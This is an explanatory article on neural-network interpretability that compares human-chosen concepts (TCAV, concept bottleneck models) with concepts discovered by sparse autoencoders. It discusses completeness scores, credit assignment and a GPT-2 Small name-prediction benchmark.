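# Whether human-chosen concepts are enough to explain a neural network, compared with concepts learned from the network

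## Chosen concepts and discovered concepts

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "zebra", through many layers of arithmetic. Training sets the numbers in those layers automatically, so nobody writes down a reason for each output, and the intermediate results are long strings of numbers without names. Interpretability researchers try to explain these computations in terms people can follow, often by describing the inside of the network through concepts, which are properties such as "striped", "bone spur" or "subject of the sentence". People can list the concepts in advance and then look for them in the network. Alternatively, an algorithm can extract recurring patterns from the network, and people then work out what each one means. Whether a list written in advance is enough to explain a network depends on what counts as an explanation and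 on how much the algorithm finds that is missing from the list.

### Activations and directions

For each input, every layer of a network produces a vector of numbers, called the layer's activation. In an image classifier, these numbers are often arranged in a grid laid over the picture. A grid of 14 by 14 positions with 512 numbers at each has 100,352 numbers per photograph. Researchers treat these either as the coordinates of a single point in a space of 100,352 dimensions or as 196 separate points, one per grid position, in a space of 512 dimensions.

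To represent a concept as a direction is to claim that the more an input shows the concept, the further its activation lies along some arrow in this space. The dot product gives the distance. For the arrow $v=(0.6,\,0.8)$, which has length 1, an activation of $(5,0)$ lies $0.6\cdot5=3$ units along and an activation of $(5,5)$ lies 7 units along. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, describe the general idea, the linear representation hypothesis, as the view that networks encode many features as sparse combinations of a shared set of directions, with only a few present in any one input. Both ways of finding concepts rely on this idea, though it remains a hypothesis.

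Networks mostly don't give each concept its own neuron, or coordinate, though that would be simpler. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) recounts how an early effort to reverse-engineer an image classifier ran into polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. The suspected cause is superposition, in which the network represents a feature through a combination of neurons and so fits in more features than it has neurons.

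A two-dimensional example shows how this can work. Only two arrows can be perpendicular in two dimensions, but three fit if they point 120 degrees apart: $d_1=(1,0)$, $d_2=(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $d_3=(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. Let each arrow stand for a concept, and let the activation be the sum of the arrows for the concepts that are present. If only the first concept is present, the activation's components along the three arrows are $1$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, so a rule that counts a concept as present when its component is positive is right about all three. The rule is also right if the first two are present, when the components are $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$ and $-1$. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, the same as when no concept is present.

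Concepts interfere much less in larger spaces. In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{768}\approx0.036$. Twenty other concepts, each present at strength 1, then add noise of about 0.16 to a reading of 1, which is harmless. A thousand at once would add about 1.1, which is more than the reading itself. So a layer can hold many more concepts than it has dimensions, as long as each input contains only a few of them.

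### "Striped" from labelled photographs

The classic way to find a chosen concept is testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). One of the networks they examined was GoogLeNet, a 2014 image classifier also called InceptionV1, which is the network in Gorton's paper.

To find a concept vector for stripes, an analyst collects photographs of striped things and random photographs, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations at one layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier, often called a linear probe, to tell the two sets of activations apart. The probe computes $w\cdot a+b$ for an activation $a$ and classifies the activation as striped when the result is positive. The boundary between the two classes is a flat surface, and $w$ is perpendicular to it, pointing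 towards the striped side. The concept vector $v$ is $w$ scaled to length 1.

So far the procedure has only located stripes. To find out whether they matter for the label "zebra", Kim and colleagues take the part of the network above the chosen layer, which turns an activation $a$ into a zebra score $h(a)$, and compute how fast the score rises when the activation moves a tiny step along $v$:

$$S(x)=\nabla h(a)\cdot v .$$

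The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which $S(x)$ is positive. It measures how consistently a direction raises the zebra score, but not by how much. A direction that raises the zebra score only slightly in every photograph still gets a TCAV score of 1.0.

Another problem is that a linear classifier returns a vector even when the "concept" is a random set of pictures. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In GoogLeNet, this test ruled out a high score for "dotted" on zebras at one middle layer. Among the remaining results, "striped" was consistently the most important texture. *FastCAV* (2025) introduces a faster way to compute the vectors and repeats the zebra test with both the new and old methods, and "striped" again influences the class.

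"Most important" here means most important among striped, dotted and zigzagged textures. The analysts chose these concepts, and they also chose photographs of the dotted and zigzagged textures as the counterexamples for "striped", so the vector stands for "striped rather than dotted or zigzagged".

### "Striped" from unlabelled activations

The other procedure starts with no concept in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rebuild the activations of a larger one. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, write it as an encoder followed by a decoder:

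$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Here $x$ is the activation and $\hat{x}$ its reconstruction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector $z$ is longer than $x$, and each of its entries has a matching column in $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is a direction in activation space. The columns together form the dictionary. Training minimises

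$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1 ,$$

the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the entries of $z$.

The penalty does real work, because with more entries than dimensions the reconstruction alone cannot settle which entries to use. Take the three arrows from before and the activation $(2,0)$. It equals $2d_1$. It also equals $3d_1+d_2+d_3$, since the three arrows sum to zero. Both rebuild the activation perfectly, but the penalty charges 2 for one and 5 for the other, so training favours the description with a single concept. (One loophole needs closing: the SAE could dodge the penalty by shrinking $z$ and lengthening the columns. Gorton blocks this by scaling each entry's activation by the length of its column.)

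Gorton trained SAEs on the first layers of GoogLeNet, using ten grid positions from each training image and dictionaries with two to eight times as many entries as there were neurons. One neuron had seemed to respond to boundaries with fur on one side; the SAE split it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one. Other entries responded to curves at orientations for which earlier researchers had found no neuron. Gorton's examples don't include an entry for stripes. This means little in an early report on a few layers, but it illustrates a practical difference between the methods. A researcher who uses TCAV to look for stripes always gets a vector, whereas an SAE produces a dictionary that may have one entry for stripes, several, or none.

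Someone then has to name the entries. The usual first step, described in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024), is to collect the images that activate each entry most. If they all show stripes, the entry is named "striped". Gorton warns that the strongest examples can look tidier than the rest, and samples images from ten levels of activation instead. It is easy to forget that an entry and its name are different things. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknowns, uses "feature" for a number that one unit of the SAE computes and "concept" for a quality that an input may or may not have.

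A human concept may also match several SAE entries together. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) give the example of "striped belly" in birds, which an SAE might divide between an entry for stripes and an entry for the belly region. Only the two entries together track the human concept well. To test such matches, the researchers build pairs of bird images that differ in one attribute, such as a solid or striped belly, and check whether the matched entries switch on and off with that attribute.

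In Rocchi and colleagues' terms, the two procedures are alternative ways to select directions in the same activation space. One selects them using labels a person provides, and the other selects them so that activations can be reconstructed from only a few directions.

### Building the concepts in

Both procedures start from a network that is already trained, whereas a concept bottleneck model (CBM) has the chosen concepts built into its design. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea for modern networks. One part of the model, $g$, predicts the listed concepts from the input, and another part, $f$, predicts the output from those concept values alone, so the whole model is $f(g(x))$. One can train the two parts separately, one after the other, or jointly with a weight that balances accuracy on the concepts against accuracy on the task. With ten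 clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, a jointly trained model graded knee x-rays with an error of 0.418 on a scale from 0 to 3, slightly better than the 0.441 of an ordinary network. With 112 attributes for 200 bird species, it misclassified 19.9% of birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. The design guarantees that the model predicts the output only from the values assigned to the named concepts, but those values can also carry other information, which researchers call leakage.

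### Readable, used, sufficient

Claims that a network "has" the concept of stripes run together several different findings.

The weakest claim is that the concept is readable, meaning that a probe can tell from the activation whether the input shows it. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) calls the search for such information concept detection. Readability is a matter of degree, measured by the probe's accuracy on new examples. Kim and colleagues found that probes for colours did well at every layer, while probes for objects improved towards the later ones. Koh and colleagues trained probes on an ordinary bird classifier and got 9% of the attributes wrong, compared with 3% for their bottleneck models.

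A layer can contain information that the network's output does not depend on. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, the second records stripes perfectly, and the output depends only on the first. A probe for stripes would score 100%, but changing the stripe coordinate would not affect the output. Koh and colleagues argue more generally that an accurate probe is necessary for a sound explanation but does not show whether the concept affects the prediction.

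To show that a network uses a concept, one has to change something and look at the output. Stevens and colleagues did this with an SAE of 24,576 entries, trained on a layer of CLIP, an image model that learned from pictures paired with text. They found an entry that responded to blue feathers. When they reduced its value on a photograph of a blue jay, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. TCAV's probe is correlational, but its score comes from the derivative of the network's own output, so Stevens and colleagues are too harsh when they claim that TCAV shows only correlation and cannot establish that a concept drives a decision. TCAV's main weakness is that the derivative describes an infinitesimal step, which may not predict what happens when a concept is removed entirely.

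Kim and colleagues tested the TCAV score against a known answer. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with the class name written in the picture as a caption, and varied how reliable the captions were between networks. Each network's accuracy on photographs without captions showed how much it had relied on them. The TCAV scores closely matched these results, including for cucumbers, where some networks relied on the caption and others on the rest of the picture.

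Suppose now that every concept on a list is both readable and used. The list may still fail to account for what the network does. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, give an extreme case, which works with as few as three concepts. Each is present or absent with the flip of a fair coin, and the output is 1 when an odd number of them are present. An analyst has listed the first two. Both are perfectly readable. Both are used, in the strongest sense: flip either one and the output flips every time. Yet someone who knows only these two can do no better than guess, because the third coin decides the matter. (TCAV would miss even the use. Adding a concept raises the score for half the inputs in the class and lowers it for the other half, so each concept scores exactly 0.5.)

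Real classifiers are less extreme than this, but the same gap remains between finding concepts that affect a prediction and having enough concepts to explain it. "Striped" is readable in GoogLeNet and affects the zebra score, but a list of only striped, dotted and zigzagged can't distinguish a zebra from a striped sofa. The blue jay experiment doesn't show that discovered concepts are sufficient either. After changing the entry, Stevens and colleagues add back the residual, the part of the activation that the SAE failed to rebuild. This isolates the effect of one entry, but it also lets anything the dictionary missed keep contributing to the prediction. Sufficiency is a property of the whole set, so testing it requires a different measurement. Yeh and colleagues use a completeness score, which measures how well the network's predictions can be recovered from the concept values alone.

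### Why choose concepts at all

The main reason to start with a chosen list of concepts is that people can say what is on it, even though every item can pass its test while the list still leaves out the decisive concept. The ten concepts in the knee study are ones that radiologists assess themselves and use in assigning the grade, so they can dispute an explanation given in those terms. Testing a new concept also takes few examples. Kim and colleagues needed only 30 search-engine pictures per concept to find that "arms" mattered more than the alternatives for the class "dumbbell".

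A human-chosen concept is defined before anyone looks for it in the network, so one can check a probe for bone spurs against labels. If somebody instead names an SAE entry "bone spurs" after looking at its top images, one can't check the name this way until somebody supplies labels, which Klotz and colleagues set out to do for birds.

People can also act on a listed concept. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) distinguishes two ways to do so in a bottleneck model. A user can correct the concept's predicted value, or edit the input so that the concept appears or disappears. In the knee study, replacing the model's values for two concepts with the true ones cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic eye disease. The model often rated mild cases as moderate, and TCAV showed that for mild cases the model was sensitive to a kind of aneurysm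 that belongs to a higher grade. A doctor who looked at the results said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight, but TCAV offered no way to do this. In a bottleneck model whose last step is linear, that weight is a single number that an engineer could reduce.

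## What it means for a set of concepts to be complete

A set of concepts is complete when its values are enough to work out what the network will output. Two inputs with the same concept values must therefore get the same output. The list of three textures is incomplete because the zebra and the striped sofa have the same values but get different outputs. Statisticians use the term "sufficient statistic" for a summary that keeps everything relevant to some quantity. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a score.

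### The completeness score

Let $a(x)$ be the activation for input $x$ at the chosen layer, and let $h$ be the rest of the network, often called the prediction head, so that the network's output is $f(x)=h(a(x))$. Let $c(x)$ be the concept values. Yeh and colleagues take the dot product of the activation with each concept vector and set it to zero below a threshold, because a low value shows only that the input is not close to the concept. They then train a decoder $D$ that turns concept values back into an activation, pass the result through $h$, and count how often the top class is correct. The score is

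$$\eta=\frac{\max_D\,\mathrm{acc}\big(h(D(c(x)))\big)-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{chance}}}{\mathrm{acc}\big(f(x)\big)-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{chance}}} .$$

With ten equally common classes, chance accuracy is 10%. If the network's accuracy is 90% and the best decoder's is 70%, the score is $0.6/0.8=0.75$.

Accuracy here means agreement with the true labels, which is a little odd for a measure of how well the concepts explain the network. Suppose the network gets 90 of 100 photographs right, and the decoded concepts also get 90 right but miss a different ten. The score is 1, although the two disagree on 20 photographs. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2024) replaces the true labels with the network's own predictions. It gives the example of a model that decides on loans, where finding out how an applicant's profession affects the decision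 doesn't require knowing whether the applicant repaid.

To test whether optimising the score leads to the right concepts, Yeh and colleagues made images for which they knew the right concepts. Each image contains a random selection from 15 shapes, in random colours and places. A network learns to answer 15 yes-or-no questions about the image, whose answers depend only on the first five shapes. One question is whether shape 3 is present, and another is whether exactly one of shapes 2 and 3 is. After training on 48,000 images, the network reached an accuracy of 0.999.

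The discovery algorithm then adjusted five concept vectors and the decoder together to recover the answers. Extra terms in its objective favoured vectors that differed from one another, and favoured similarity among the image patches nearest to each vector. Twenty graduate students, eight for each method, looked at the ten patches nearest to each vector and picked the shape they had in common. They identified all five relevant shapes for this algorithm. The average was 3.9 for principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, and 3.0 for ACE. ACE clusters image patches and keeps the clusters with the best TCAV scores, so it selects concepts for their individual importance. In one failure, it returned the same shape twice.

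The result shows that optimising completeness can recover the right concepts when a short list of nameable shapes is known to be enough. The researchers also gave the algorithm the number of concepts to find. For an ordinary network, nobody knows in advance whether such a list is enough or how many concepts to look for.

On real data, Yeh and colleagues found four concepts with a completeness of 0.97 in a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. If chance is 50%, predictions decoded from the concepts were right about 89% of the time. However, the decoder receives more than four numbers per review, because each concept has a value for every stretch of ten consecutive words, and the decoder receives all of these values in order. In an image layer with 49 grid positions, four concepts would give it 196 numbers.

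### Credit for each concept

A score for the whole set leaves open how much each concept contributes. Yeh and colleagues divide the credit with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort, and call the result ConceptSHAP. For a set $C$ of $m$ concepts, concept $i$ receives

$$s_i=\sum_{S\subseteq C\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[\eta(S\cup\{i\})-\eta(S)\big].$$

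The formula is equivalent to adding the concepts to an empty list one at a time, in random order, and measuring how much completeness rises when concept $i$ is added. The credit for concept $i$ is the average rise over all orders.

In the earlier example of three coins, where the output is 1 when an odd number of concepts are present, every set of one or two concepts has a completeness of 0 and the full set has a completeness of 1. Completeness therefore rises from 0 to 1 only when the last concept is added. Each concept is last in a third of the possible orders, so each gets a credit of $\tfrac13$.

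According to *On Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019), only one rule for dividing credit among concepts meets four conditions. The credits must add up to the completeness of the whole set, interchangeable concepts must get equal credit, a concept that never changes the score must get none, and the credits for a sum of two scores must equal the sums of the credits for each score. The second condition makes a concept's credit depend on which other concepts people include. If "striped" alone has a completeness of 0.6 and someone adds "banded" with identical values, the total stays at 0.6 and each concept gets 0.3.

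In the film reviews, a concept for negation ("not", "never") received a credit of 0.306, and one for outright criticism ("worst", "awful") received 0.280. Two mostly positive concepts received 0.174 and 0.141. The four credits add up to 0.90 instead of 0.97, perhaps because Yeh and colleagues estimate them by regression. Yeh and colleagues also added phrases typical of each concept to the end of reviews. Outright criticism lowered the average prediction from 0.516 to 0.103, while negation lowered it only to 0.364, and random sentences barely changed it. Negation therefore had a weaker effect than outright criticism, despite its higher credit. Yeh and colleagues suspect that negation identifies mildly negative reviews that outright criticism misses. If so, it adds more to the completeness of the set even though it changes individual predictions less.

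### Three errors and an inequality

Finding the score requires training a decoder to make predictions. Methods such as SAEs already train a decoder to reconstruct activations, and Kůr and colleagues show what a good reconstruction guarantees about completeness.

Let an encoder $E$ compute the concept values, $c(x)=E(a(x))$, and let $D$ rebuild the activation from them. Three errors matter, all of them root-mean-square averages over the same distribution of inputs:

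$$\mathrm{RE}=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a(x)-D(c(x))\rVert^2},$$

$$\mathrm{FE}=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)-h(D(c(x)))\rVert^2},$$

$$\mathrm{MCE}=\inf_{r}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)-r(c(x))\rVert^2}.$$

The reconstruction error (RE) is the distance between the original and rebuilt activations. The fidelity error (FE) is the distance between the network's outputs on the two. The model completeness error (MCE) measures how closely the best possible function $r$, called a readout, could recover the network's output from the concept values, without using the rebuilt activation.

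Suppose that the head never stretches a distance by more than a factor $L$, so that $\lVert h(a)-h(a')\rVert\le L\lVert a-a'\rVert$ for any two activations. Mathematicians call $L$ a Lipschitz constant. Applied to an activation and its reconstruction, the condition says that the output error on each input is at most $L$ times the reconstruction error on that input. Squaring, averaging and taking the root preserves this, so $\mathrm{FE}\le L\cdot\mathrm{RE}$. Decoding the concept values and then applying the head is itself one possible readout, and the best readout can't do worse than this one, so $\mathrm{MCE}\le\mathrm{FE}$. Together,

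$$\mathrm{MCE}\le\mathrm{FE}\le L\cdot\mathrm{RE}.$$

If the reconstruction is perfect, the concepts are complete, whatever the head does.

For imperfect reconstructions, the bound needs a finite $L$. Most common heads have one, but for a deep head the easy way to find it is to multiply the constants of its layers, which can give a value far too high to be useful. The bound also needs a decoder. Concept vectors that people fit one by one with labelled examples come without one, so the guarantee doesn't cover them directly, as Kůr and colleagues note. An analyst could supply a decoder by regressing the activations on the concept values, and the inequality would then hold for those concepts with that decoder.

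In a concept bottleneck model, the concept values are the activation at the bottleneck, so there is nothing to rebuild and all three errors are zero. Such a model is complete by construction, no matter how much leakage its concept values contain.

### Most of the variance, none of the behaviour

The inequality implies that the concepts are complete if the reconstruction error is small enough, but it does not imply the converse. How small the error must be depends on what information the head uses.

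Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates with mean zero, the first with variance 99 and the second with variance 1, and the output is the second coordinate. A single concept equal to the first coordinate accounts for 99% of the variance. Its decoder returns the first coordinate unchanged and 0 for the second, so the reconstruction error is 1, compared with 10 for a decoder that always returns zero. The network's output on the rebuilt activation is always 0, so the fidelity error is also 1, the same as with no concepts at all. No other readout can do better, since the first coordinate contains no information about the second, so the model completeness error is 1 too. With $L=1$, the inequality becomes $1\le1\le1$, which holds even though the concept explains nothing about the output.

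By contrast, a concept for the second coordinate accounts for 1% of the variance and leaves a reconstruction error of about 9.95, but its other two errors are zero. Choosing between the two concepts by reconstruction error would therefore select the wrong one, as would using PCA to find a single direction. Yeh and colleagues' proof that PCA's directions maximise a version of their score relies on strict assumptions, including that the head preserves distances. That assumption fails here because the head discards the first coordinate.

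How close real networks come to this depends on where the reconstruction errors fall. Kůr and colleagues tested ResNet-50, an image classifier, with five ways of extracting 5, 25 or 50 concepts, including PCA and an SAE. The fidelity error was about a quarter of $L\cdot\mathrm{RE}$ just before the final layer and about a tenth one stage earlier, compared with a ratio of 1 in the two-coordinate example. The ratios were lower because the reconstruction errors lay mostly in directions that have little effect on the head's output. At the earlier stage, errors at different grid positions also partly cancelled when the head averaged them. A lower ratio doesn't make the concepts good explanations, though. The error in the predicted class's score was still around 6, and raising one class score by 6 while the others stay fixed multiplies that class's odds by about 400.

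### Reading out the output and rerunning the network

Researchers can test whether a set of concepts is sufficient by predicting the network's output from the concept values or by running the network on activations rebuilt from those values, and the two tests can give different results.

Suppose one coordinate of an activation is $2$ at a light-to-dark edge, $-2$ at a dark-to-light edge and $0$ where there is no edge, and the head outputs its absolute value. Half the inputs have an edge, with both kinds equally common. The concept "edge" is 1 when there is an edge and 0 otherwise. Multiplying this value by 2 gives the output exactly, so the model completeness error is zero. But for an edge, the decoder with the smallest reconstruction error returns the average activation of all edges, which is 0. The head then outputs 0 for every input, and the fidelity error is about 1.41.

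A decoder trained for the final prediction, as in Yeh and colleagues' score, could return $2$ for every edge. The output would then always be right, but half of the rebuilt edges would have the wrong sign and the reconstruction error would rise from 1.41 to 2. Their score therefore falls between the two tests. It keeps the original head, which a free readout would replace, but it doesn't require the decoded activation to resemble the real one.

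In the stricter 2019 version, Yeh and colleagues projected each activation onto the space spanned by the concept vectors instead of training a decoder. The projection keeps the part of the activation that lies in that space and discards the rest. They ran the head on the projection and compared its loss with that of the full network. A second score in the same paper subtracts the projection from the activation and measures how much the outputs still vary. In the two-coordinate example, a concept vector along the first coordinate scores zero on both.

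A successful readout shows that the concept values contain the information. A successful run on rebuilt activations also shows that the network's own later layers can use the information in that form, which is closer to a claim about how the network works. In the ResNet-50 test, this distinction mattered little: Kůr and colleagues fitted new readouts, and the best reduced the rebuilt network's error by at most about 9%. But both heads in that test are linear, so it can't show how large the difference would be when many nonlinear layers remain.

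The same distinction affects explanations of single predictions. When the decoder and head are both linear, one can assign each concept a contribution so that the contributions plus a constant add up exactly to the network's output on the rebuilt activation. This sum therefore differs from the original output by the full fidelity error.

### The concept that is the answer

Take a single concept, "the class the network will predict". Its value determines the prediction, so the set is complete, but it explains nothing.

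A formula by Feng and colleagues makes this concrete for one concept and two classes. Code the presence or absence of the concept, and the two possible predictions, as $+1$ and $-1$. The best agreement with the network that anyone can reach from the concept is

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\sum_{\ell=\pm1}\Pr(c=\ell)\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,f(x)\mid c(x)=\ell\,]\,\big| ,$$

because for each value of the concept the best guess is the more common prediction. Suppose that 40% of photographs show stripes, and that the network predicts "zebra" for 90% of those and for 5% of the rest. The two conditional averages are $0.8$ and $-0.9$, and the agreement is $0.5+0.5\,(0.4\cdot0.8+0.6\cdot0.9)=0.93$. Against a chance level of 0.5, "striped" has a completeness of 0.86. For the circular concept, both averages have size 1 and the completeness is 1. By this measure, it is the better explanation.

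Complete sets of concepts are easy to find. The last layer of a typical classifier computes each class score as the dot product of the activation with that class's weight vector, plus a constant. These weight vectors are directions in activation space, so they form a complete concept set. An algorithm that optimised only completeness could return them.

This is why Yeh and colleagues add the terms for coherent and distinct concepts, and why they test separately whether people can understand the result. For a network that classifies animals, they showed ten participants four image patches for a concept and asked which of three further patches belonged with them. Participants chose correctly 73% of the time for the new method, 60% for a clustering method and 27% for PCA, compared with 33% for guessing. These figures are rough because each method was tested on three concepts. Kůr and colleagues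 likewise guarantee only the recovery of outputs and leave the meaning of the concepts to other tests.

A clear concept can predict the output without being part of how the network computes it. Yeh and colleagues describe a network that sorts handwritten digits into odd and even, where concepts for "4" and "5" help to predict the answer but may not be the right ones. Even a random direction carries some predictive information. Completeness is evidence that nothing important is missing, but interventions are still needed to test whether the network uses the concepts.

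### Complete at which layer, and for which inputs

A completeness score depends on the layer where it is measured, even when the concepts and the network stay the same. In the three-coin example, the three coins are complete at the input. If a later layer holds only one number, which records whether the count is odd, the separate coins can't be recovered from that layer, and "odd" is complete on its own. Yeh and colleagues start from the layer nearest the output and move back until they reach one that suits the user. Layers near the output encode more abstract concepts that cover larger parts of the image, but concepts that merely restate the answer are also easiest to find there.

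The choice of inputs can matter even more. Suppose a network classifies the captioned photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers by reading only the captions. The concepts "zebra visible", "cab visible" and "cucumber visible" recover every prediction if all the captions are right, but do no better than chance if someone shuffles them. Methods that use human-chosen concepts usually compute their explanations on a set of labelled images. Ramaswamy (2023) calls this set a probe dataset in *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* and includes its choice among the overlooked factors. Averages also give little weight to rare cases. If a concept matters in only 1% of photographs, leaving it out lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point. For a network that is right 90% of the time on ten classes, the score would still be about 0.99.

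Completeness also depends on which output the concepts must recover. Suppose a network gives half of its zebra photographs a probability of 0.99 and the other half 0.55. A concept that reveals only the top class is complete if we measure accuracy, but it isn't enough to recover the probabilities. The best estimate from it for any zebra photograph is 0.77, which is always off by 0.22. The model completeness error would reflect this, but it is in the units of the output, so it means little until compared with how much the output varies.

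The decoder may be the hardest choice to settle. A linear formula given the values of all three coins can do no better than predict 0.5 for every input, because no single coin is correlated with the output. A decoder that can count gets every case right. A weak decoder can therefore make a complete set look useless. A very strong decoder creates the opposite problem, because it can use details that no reader of the explanation would notice. If the value of "striped" is 0.70 for one class and 0.71 for another, a person reads both as "striped", while a flexible decoder separates the classes perfectly. The model completeness error allows any readout, so it would count that set as complete. Yeh and colleagues use a small network with 500 hidden units as their decoder. This is a reasonable compromise, but the definition of completeness doesn't specify how much a decoder can compute before the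 decoder, rather than the list of concepts, accounts for the output.

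## A small task that chosen concepts explain well

It is easier to choose the layer, inputs, output and decoder for a narrow task that researchers already understand. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) uses such a task, which three chosen attributes explain very well.

The network is GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the next token should be "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, since Mary is the indirect object of "gave".

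Wang and colleagues had already identified 26 attention heads that GPT-2 Small uses to do this. Attention heads are components that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head computes a query vector at the current token, and a key vector and a value vector at each earlier token. The larger the dot product of the query with a token's key, the more of that token's value the head copies. In simplified form, some of the 26 heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others carry this information to the last token, where it reduces copying from "John". A final group, the name movers, then copies the other name.

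### Three attributes and a sum

Makelov and colleagues describe each prompt by the repeated name (John), the other name (Mary), and their order, meaning whether the other name comes first or second. Each value of an attribute, such as "the other name is Mary", is one chosen concept with one vector. To rebuild the activation for a prompt $p$, they add three of these vectors to the average activation $\bar a$ over all prompts:

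$$\hat a(p)=\bar a+u_{\text{other = Mary}}+u_{\text{repeated = John}}+u_{\text{order = other first}} .$$

The vector for "the other name is Mary" is the average activation over all prompts with that property, minus $\bar a$. (Averaging works here because the attributes vary independently. In general, the researchers recommend a least-squares fit.)

Suppose each activation has two numbers and the mean activation is $\bar a=(2,1)$. If the activations for prompts with Mary as the other name average $(5,1)$, the vector for Mary in that role is $(5,1)-(2,1)=(3,0)$. If the vector for John as the repeated name is $(0,2)$ and the vector for the order is $(0.5,-0.5)$, the rebuilt activation is $(2,1)+(3,0)+(0,2)+(0.5,-0.5)=(5.5,\,2.5)$. If the real activation is $(5.6,\,2.3)$, the residual is $(0.1,\,-0.2)$.

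The prompts draw on 216 names, which gives $216\cdot215\cdot2=92{,}880$ combinations of the three attributes. A dictionary with a separate vector for every combination could rebuild the activations well, but it would be a lookup table, and changing one attribute would mean replacing the whole description. The sum is more restricted because it has only $216+216+2=434$ vectors and each always appears at the same strength, whereas an SAE can vary the strength of its entries. Fixed strengths make sense for this task because a name is either in the sentence or not. The 434 vectors share the 64 dimensions of the activations, and three are used at a time.

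The researchers computed the vectors from 20,000 prompts, separately for the queries, keys, values and outputs of the 26 heads, and used another 5,000 prompts for validation. All the prompts come from three sentence templates filled with different names, places and objects. GPT-2 Small's top prediction was correct on about 91% of test prompts, and the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one on about 99%. The log-probabilities of the two names differed by 3.3 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 27 to 1. The attributes have to explain this difference, called the logit difference.

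### Rebuilding, editing and taking attention apart

Makelov and colleagues tested whether the attributes are sufficient by replacing the activations in a group of heads with their reconstructions from the attributes. They then ran the rest of the model, rather than fitting a separate readout, and compared the logit difference with the original model's.

They also tested whether the reconstructions are necessary by removing them and keeping only the average activation plus the residual. If the residual contains nothing useful, the model should do as badly as it does on the average activation alone. Suppose the logit difference falls from 3.3 to 0.3 with the average alone, and to 0.6 with the average plus the residual. The residual then recovers 0.3 of the 3.0 lost, so the score is $1-0.3/3.0=0.9$. The missing 0.1 is due to useful information that the three attributes left out. The researchers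 judged the approximation excellent on both tests.

The average activation stays in place throughout, which makes the explanation easier. It contains whatever the prompts have in common, such as their grammar, so the three attributes only have to explain which of two names the model predicts, not why it predicts a name at all. For arbitrary text, the average would account for much less of the prediction.

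The next test changes one attribute, turning Mary into Mike by subtracting Mary's vector from the real activation and adding Mike's. If Mike's vector is $(-1,1)$, the activation $(5.6,\,2.3)$ becomes $(1.6,\,3.3)$, and the residual stays the same. For comparison, the researchers ran the model on the same sentence with "Mike" in place of "Mary" and copied the resulting activations into the original run. They edited several heads at once to get a clear effect. They computed all the edits in advance because an edit to an early head already changes the later ones, so repeating it there could subtract a vector that is no longer present.

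The edit and the transplant led to the same next token more than 80% of the time. For the repeated name, this is weak evidence of precise control, because the unedited model usually gave the same token as the transplant too. The evidence therefore comes mainly from the other name and the order. A revised version of the study, published under the same title (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025), adds a check with linear probes. After an edit, the probes generally detected the new value of the edited attribute and the old values of the other two.

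Makelov and colleagues tested interpretability last, using the vectors to break down attention scores. Checking whether each vector matches its label would be pointless, because its meaning is set by definition. If a query and a key are each a sum of attribute vectors, their dot product is a sum of smaller dot products, one for each pair of vectors. For one name mover in layer 10, most of these were close to zero. The exceptions included the product of the repeated name's vectors in the query and key, and that of the order vectors, as Wang and colleagues' account predicts.

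The vectors for the other name also interacted negatively, which that account had not described. This head reduces copying from both names, so in effect only the order distinguishes them. A list of concepts written in advance can therefore still lead to discoveries about how those concepts interact, although it can't reveal a concept missing from it.

### How SAEs did on the same task

The researchers built these vectors as a benchmark for SAEs. They trained some SAEs only on activations from the task's prompts and others on activations from general web text. The task-trained SAEs rebuilt the activations significantly, but not disastrously, worse than the three-attribute sum, and the SAEs trained on web text did worse still.

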